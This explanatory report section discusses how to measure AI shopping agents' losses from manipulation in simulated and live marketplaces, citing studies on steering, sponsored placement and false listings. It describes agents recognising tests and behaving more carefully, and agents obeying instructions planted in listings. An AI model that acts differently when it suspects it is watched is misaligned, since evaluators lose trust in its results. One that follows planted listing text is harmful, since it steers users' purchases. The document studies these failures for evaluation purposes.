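Some agents recognise that they are being tested, as those in the July Arena games did, and may then behave more carefully. This extra care could be greater in the manipulated market than in the honest one, because a blatantly false listing looks more like a test than an ordinary listing. The result from the honest market would then be realistic, but the test would underestimate the loss from manipulation.

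An agent is less likely to recognize a test if the tester puts manipulation in only a small share of the tasks and makes the rest of the market realistic. Li and colleagues modelled their marketplaces on real platforms, and two other researchers compared each one with the original. Li and colleagues also invented all the product and brand names so that agents couldn't rely on what they already knew about a product. But a shop full of unknown brands may itself make an agent suspect a test.

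The agent may write in its recorded reasoning that it suspects a test, but it may also suspect one without saying so. A more direct check is to tell the agent in some runs that it is in a simulation. If its manipulation loss falls sharply, its other results are less reliable. If the loss doesn't change, either knowing about the test makes little difference or the agent had already recognised it.

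### From simulation to live trade

The size of a loss can vary greatly even between simulations. In Li and colleagues' shop, sponsored placement alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of best purchases from 100% to 63.3%. In Liu's test, sponsored placement raised bookings of the overpriced option only from 11% to 12% and left overall success unchanged. Liu suggests this may be because the agents were told to choose the cheapest suitable option and had only six options, all with visible prices. The models were also different. Neither figure is therefore a good prediction for a particular real shop.

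*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that agents complete far fewer tasks on live websites than earlier results suggested, and that a failure there can come from the agent or the site. For example, a shop might block automated visitors or not state a delivery charge. In a live test, the tester also doesn't know the best available result, because prices and stock keep changing.

After a simulation, a sensible next step is a small live trial with a strict spending limit. A careful human shopper could do each task at the same time as the agent to give a rough estimate of the best result. The tester could then add manipulative text, but only to listings in a shop whose owner has agreed. If the agents rank in the same order as in the simulation, the simulation is useful for choosing between them, even if the losses differ in size.

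### Whether the two can really be separated

One objection to this design is that resisting manipulation is partly a trading skill. Any careful buyer would check an electrician's licence, for example, and the check would catch an honest mistake as well as a lie. An agent that checks poorly may therefore have both a larger baseline loss and a larger manipulation loss.

Li and colleagues' results support this objection. They traced the failures in their steered marketplaces to three habits: stopping the search too soon, giving one of the user's preferences a priority the user never stated, and buying before confirming important facts such as the full price. All three would also hurt an agent's choices in an honest marketplace. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 Terra write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool for checking its decision, it made the best purchase under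 steering 66.7% of the time, up from 11.7%. Similar advice in the prompt alone raised the rate only to 30%.

The two losses measure results under two conditions and don't have to come from unrelated abilities. A car's stopping distances on dry and wet roads both depend on its brakes and tyres, but a driver still needs to know both. An agent that does well in an honest market may still do badly in a manipulated or steered one. In Li and colleagues' largest shop, with 2,112 products per task, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 90% of the time without steering and never with it.

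Some manipulation has little to do with checking facts, since an agent that obeys an instruction planted in a listing may still know which offer is cheapest. For false claims, a third market can measure part of the overlap between poor competence and susceptibility to manipulation. In this market, the tester adds the same false statement to a listing as a clerical error, without persuasive language. Suppose agent A gains $9 with an accurate listing, $7 with the clerical error and $5 when the seller promotes the false statement persuasively. Of its $4 manipulation loss, $2 comes from failing to check the fact and $2 from the persuasion.
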